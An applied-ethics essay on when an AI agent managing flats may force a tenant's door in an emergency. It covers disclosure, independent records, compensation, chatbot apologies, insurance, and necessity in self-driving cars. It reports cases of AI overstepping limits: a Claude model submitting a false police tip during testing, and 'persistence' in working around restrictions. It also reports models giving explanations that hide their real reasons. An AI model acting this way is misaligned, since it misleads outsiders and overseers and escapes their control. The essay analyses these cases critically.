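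Another developer, Anthropic, describes the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). When someone's life is at risk, Claude should point people to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the business using it has instructed. During long tasks, Anthropic thinks pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. If waiting would seriously hold up the work, Claude should look for a way to put the question to a person or make its choices reversible. If it cannot do a task as specified, it should say so rather than bypass a safeguard. Anthropic also wants Claude to take responsibility for its mistakes and to report its own rogue behaviour to the people it works for. Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but admits that the models may not always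 live up to it.

In the burst pipe case, both sets of rules favour sending the locksmith, ringing the duty manager and letting her decide whether to force the door. If the company has already told the agent to force a door whenever water is visibly escaping and nobody answers, the agent is applying a decision people made in advance. Neither developer gives its models general permission to override strangers' claims whenever the benefits are large enough.

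The rules about owning up are mostly about being open with the people who instruct the agent, and the tenant may not be one of them. An agent could report the forced entry faithfully to the company and comply with its developer's rules, while the tenant still came home to a broken door and no explanation, so the company has to make telling him part of the agent's job.

### The record and the message

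Feinberg's hiker had to judge the danger while cold and frightened, and then remember the situation accurately. Before the outcome is known, an agent can save the sensor readings, the times of its calls and the alternatives it considered. The tenant can later check these against the records on his own phone and what his neighbours saw.

The agent's explanation of its choice is less reliable. In a 2023 study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues reordered the answer options in a prompt's sample questions so that the right answer was always A. The models often switched to A on new questions and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. So the company should keep records that the agent did not write, such as the telephone log and the locksmith's photographs of the pipe. It should also give the tenant a copy, so that he too has the evidence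 that breaking his door was necessary.

Telling the tenant what happened is the easiest duty to hand over to an agent, because it can send a message seconds after the locksmith closes the valve. The tenant has not been answering his phone, so somebody should also tape a note to the door. Both should state what happened, why, what the locksmith touched, how to get the new key, and whom to contact about the damage. They should also make clear that a program authorised the entry. To challenge the agent's judgment, the tenant needs to know what information it had, as he would with a caretaker, and also what threshold the company set and who approved it.

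Chatbot companies face a similar duty when they break a user's confidence to protect someone's life. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that human reviewers would examine conversations in which a ChatGPT user seemed to be planning to harm others. It said it might report imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. At the time, it did not report cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month it introduced parental controls that could alert a parent if reviewers saw signs that a teenager was in acute distress.

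These announcements gave users general notice in advance but did not promise to tell a particular user afterwards that his conversation had been read and passed on. Under American health privacy rules, a doctor who reports that an adult patient is a victim of abuse must normally tell the patient promptly, unless this would put the patient at risk of serious harm. A chatbot company could adopt the same rule, and delay the notice when it might provoke the violence that the referral was meant to prevent. Someone the company has wrongly reported has an obvious interest in finding out.

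### A false tip to the police

A company can disclose only what it knows its agents have done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several kinds of unintended action by Claude models during tests and internal work. Some involved the websites of US federal, state and local agencies. These cases are a useful test of disclosure because Anthropic had to tell outsiders about actions they had not noticed. The actions were not justified overrides, however, because there was no emergency and nobody's life or property depended on what the models did.

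The Philadelphia police have a website that invites tips about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form there at 11:27 p.m. on July 18, falsely claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The model had been inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms.

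That omission helps explain what happened, but it doesn't change what the police were owed. Anthropic could permit its own model to send forms, but it couldn't release the model or itself from the duty to the police not to waste their time with invented evidence. Similarly, the property company can authorise the agent to act for it, but only the tenant can waive the tenant's claim.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. For the first 72 days, nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip. The remaining nine look more like an ordinary delay in passing on bad news. A faster procedure for contacting outsiders would have shortened only those nine days. Shortening the first 72 would have required better monitoring of what the model was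 sending. A hiker who breaks a window knows it at once, but a company may have a complete log of its agent's acts and still not know what the agent did, because nobody has read the log.

The notice was late but useful. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then searched their records and found that the website had marked the tip as spam and that investigators had never received it. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, but the best evidence about this one was in the police's files. This is a reason to report even an apparently harmless infringement, since the infringer often can't tell whether it was harmless. For example, Thomson's parent may think he has crossed an empty meadow when he has driven over something the landowner planted last week.

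Anthropic notified each agency involved but did not name the organisations in its public report, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This seems a reasonable way to treat people with different interests in the same facts. The tenant should likewise receive all the information about his own door, while the other residents need to know only that the company sometimes forces entry, and when.

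### Repairs, payment and who funds them

The agent can book a carpenter and have a temporary lock on the door by morning, but it should let the tenant choose the new door. He picked the old one, and if the agent ordered a cheaper model in the wrong colour, it would be making a second decision about his home without asking him. Acting quickly can do harm here, because a repair finished before he wakes up leaves him nothing to decide.

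The company has to pay, since the agent has no money of its own. It could let the agent approve claims of up to, say, $1,000 on its own, so that the tenant gets his $600 the same day. He may have other losses, such as a night in a hotel because the lock would not close, so he should be able to dispute the figure before a body independent of the company, such as a housing ombudsman or a small claims court. Whether the company may then ask the four neighbours to contribute depends on what beneficiaries owe, but the tenant should not have to wait while they argue.

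Insurance may not cover the damage. Standard American business policies exclude damage that the policyholder expected or intended, and the locksmith broke the door on purpose. These policies usually make an exception for reasonable force used to protect people or property, but only where the force causes bodily injury. A company that wants cover for its agent's justified overrides may have to negotiate for it. Otherwise its policy will cover accidents but exclude the deliberate acts for which the company most clearly owes something.

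Lawmakers have tried arrangements that pay the victim before anyone settles who was responsible. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. New Zealand has a public scheme that pays for accidental injuries whoever was at fault, but it does not cover property damage, such as a broken door. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund for damage that no policy covered. A fund would be useful if the company were bankrupt, or if nobody could work out whose agent had acted. But the tenant would not learn from a fund's payment who had entered his flat, so the payment cannot replace the message and the record.

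### Whether an agent can apologise

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that a paragraph of remorse at the end of the agent's message would not be a real apology. They give the example of a user who told Microsoft's Copilot that an answer it had given some days earlier had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and asked what the topic had been.

Magnus and colleagues compare apologies like this with a demanding ideal that the philosopher Nick Smith calls a *categorical apology*. Smith lists twelve features of such an apology, including that the speaker accepts responsibility for a wrong, has the standing to accept it, names the moral principle at stake, feels appropriate emotions and commits to reform. The recorded apology that a bank plays to callers on hold has two or three of these features, and Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's apology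 does little better.

Falling short of an ideal does not prove that something is no apology at all, so they add three arguments:

1. To apologise is to do something, and not merely to report a fact. It requires attitudes about oneself, and producing sentences with "I" in them does not supply these.
2. People can usefully pretend that a chatbot makes assertions, because the pretence may help them learn about the world. If they pretend that it apologises, they learn only about an imaginary speaker.
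3. An apology repairs a relationship between two parties who can hold each other to account. A chatbot cannot commit itself to do better, and it tends to apologise whenever someone complains, whether or not it did anything wrong.

The first argument depends on what goes on inside these models, which is disputed. Magnus and colleagues cite two philosophers who think chatbots probably have representations at least somewhat like beliefs. The third argument depends partly on chatbots forgetting a conversation once the user closes the window. The building agent may keep the same records for years, and it could reliably call the tenant's sister first next time. But the company decides whether the agent keeps its memory, its instructions or its job, so any promise about next year has to come from the company.

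Helmreich's account of blameless apology supports the same conclusion. One of the four features he identifies is that the injurer interrupts what he was doing. An agent managing 500 flats at once interrupts nothing when it writes to the tenant, whereas a human manager who phones the tenant at nine in the morning and stays on the line while he complains has to put other things aside for him.

Research on how people respond to apologies from machines can make these doubts seem irrelevant. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies published between 2020 and 2023, along with the earlier work behind them. They think an apology can give the recipient emotional support, reaffirm the rules that the offender broke, and convey information about what went wrong. Several early studies found that an apology from a robot or a program can repair trust, but the effects were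 mixed. In one, an apology made a robot likeable again but did much less to restore people's view of its intelligence. In a 2010 experiment described by Magnus and colleagues, people judged a robot more competent and likeable, and felt closer to it, if it apologised. People who cared about their relationship with the robot responded particularly well to the apology, while those with a more utilitarian outlook responded better to compensation.

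Magnus and colleagues argue about what a chatbot can do, not about how its words make people feel, so these findings do not refute them. If they are right, the findings are a reason for caution. Harland and colleagues warn that people can trust a system too much as well as too little. Suppose a warm, fluent message calms the tenant so well that he never asks for his $600. The apology would count as a success by the usual measures, even though it left him worse off.

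Harland and colleagues identify twelve components of an apology. A speaker can put nine of them into words, and the table applies these to the burst pipe. The other three are listening to the victim, showing concern, and doing what one has promised.

| Component | Does it belong in the message to the tenant? | Who should supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A word such as "sorry" | Yes | A manager |
| Accepting responsibility | Yes, for deciding to enter | A manager |
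| Showing awareness of the effects | Yes | The agent, which can also ask what it has missed |
| Explanation | Yes | The agent |
| Admitting a moral failing | No, because the entry was right | Nobody |
| Regret | Yes, for the door and the intrusion | A manager |
| Promise of reform | Only if something could have gone better, such as keeping a spare key | The company |
| Offer of repair | Yes | The agent, within its budget |
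| Asking for forgiveness | No, because there is no wrong to forgive | Nobody |

The agent's part in this is mostly to state facts and make offers, which it can do without the word "I". Magnus and colleagues mention the proposal that chatbots should avoid first-person language, though they allow that there may be good practical reasons for using it. A message that reads "The company forced your door at 2:20 a.m., and Ms Ortiz will ring you at nine" gives the tenant what he needs without suggesting that the program was troubled by what happened.

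### When a car has to choose

The tenant can get his door back, but repair may be impossible when a driverless car cannot avoid hitting somebody yet can affect whom it hits. For such cases, the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed in 2017 that engineers look to the legal doctrine of necessity for guidance. He hoped that people who disagree about moral theory could still agree on principles that courts had worked out. The law distinguishes justification from excuse, forbids intentional killing outside self-defence, and generally avoids measuring lives and other goods on a single scale. It also takes account of people's particular rights, responsibilities and obligations.

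The distinction between justification and excuse matters more for a self-driving car than for a human driver. A driver who swerves in panic may have an excuse, but engineers who decide months earlier how a car will swerve can't claim they panicked, so they need a justification.

Geoff Keeling replied in 2018 that Santoni de Sio's answer would not produce the agreement he wanted, because it relies on principles that utilitarians have reason to reject. Keeling offered a partial answer based on a different reading of necessity, which he thought utilitarians, contractualists and deontologists could all accept. Its central idea is *Pareto efficiency*, on which one outcome is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose a car will kill two people if it brakes in a straight line, but only one of them if it swerves. Swerving saves one and leaves the other no worse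 off.

Keeling's answer is partial because most hard cases are not like this. If swerving would kill a bystander who was otherwise safe, the principle gives no guidance, because swerving is worse for her. The principle also doesn't cover the burst pipe at first, since forcing the door leaves the tenant $600 worse off. But if the company pays for the door and makes up for the disturbance, the neighbours gain and nobody loses. Compensation can turn a property override into a change that everyone has reason to accept. No payment can give the bystander such a reason, even if the manufacturer provides for her family.

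### Whether ready payment becomes a licence

If paying for the door makes the override acceptable, a company might conclude that it can force doors whenever it is willing to pay. An agent that reasoned this way would treat $600 as the price of entry. It would reduce the tenant's claim to a right to be either left alone or paid, which seemed too weak for ordinary property.

Some evidence suggests that payment affects people in this way. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Lateness at those centres eventually rose to about twice its original level, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt they owed it to the teachers to be on time, and came to see lateness as something they could buy.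 The managers who set a program's budget could lose a similar feeling of obligation, though the program itself has none.

A more direct worry is how low the threshold for breaking in would be for an agent that simply compared expected costs. Forcing the door costs $600 and a real leak costs $20,000, so the agent would break in whenever the chance of a real leak exceeded 3 per cent. The table shows what would happen over 100 alarms if the agent forced the door every time. The last column shows the advantage, in Thomson's sense, for a neighbour who stands to lose $5,000.

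| Alarms that are real | Damage prevented | Damage to doors | Doors broken for nothing | Each neighbour's advantage per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $80,000 | $60,000 | 96 | $200 |
| 50% | $1,000,000 | $60,000 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 90% | $1,800,000 | $60,000 | 10 | $4,500 |

All three rows show a profit, even the first, where the alarms are so poor that 96 tenants would come home to a door broken because of a faulty sensor. The company could afford to pay every one of them. Thomson's test forbids the entries in the first row, because each neighbour's advantage is smaller than the tenant's loss. It probably permits those in the last row. Whether it permits those in the middle row depends on how much more good is sufficient, and on how much worse a forced entry is for the tenant than a $600 bill.

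One safeguard is for the agent to assume, when deciding whether to enter, that the tenant will not be compensated, and to arrange payment only afterwards. This departs from Bazargan-Forward's view that the prospect of compensation can make a doubtful infringement permissible. He may be right about a person who faces such a choice once, but an agent faces it every week, and its employer saves money whenever it judges the tenant's loss to be small. The safeguard would occasionally forbid an entry that the tenant would have gladly accepted in return for payment, but that seems a minor drawback.

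Agents also repeat their mistakes. A caretaker who panics breaks one door, but a model that manages thousands of buildings may misread the same kind of sensor in all of them on the first cold night of the year. A burglar could also get an agent to open a door by making it believe there was a leak. And some models already tend to push past obstacles. Fortune reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. An agent with that habit should not judge whether there is an emergency behind a locked door or the door is merely in its way. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

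If nine alarms in ten are real, an agent that never overrides anyone's claim would cost the neighbours $1.8 million over 100 alarms to save $60,000 worth of doors. Most of the doors' owners would probably think this policy absurd, especially since leaks from the flats above could flood their homes too. The policy would be even worse if the agent had heard someone calling for help behind the door.

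An agent that cannot override a right on its own authority can still act. It can send the locksmith, wake the duty manager and show her the readings. If she decides while he is still on the road, waiting for her approval does not delay help for the neighbours. The agent's own judgment matters only when nobody answers, and the company can make that rarer by having two people on call, or by deciding in advance which emergencies justify forcing a door.

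Somebody other than the agent should review each of the few entries that remain, because paying the tenant promptly does not show that the company was right to enter. The reviewer should check whether there was really a leak, whether a key would have been enough, and how soon the tenant was told. If the reviewer keeps finding that doors were broken when there was no leak, the company should raise the threshold for entry or withdraw the agent's authority, even if every tenant has accepted the money.
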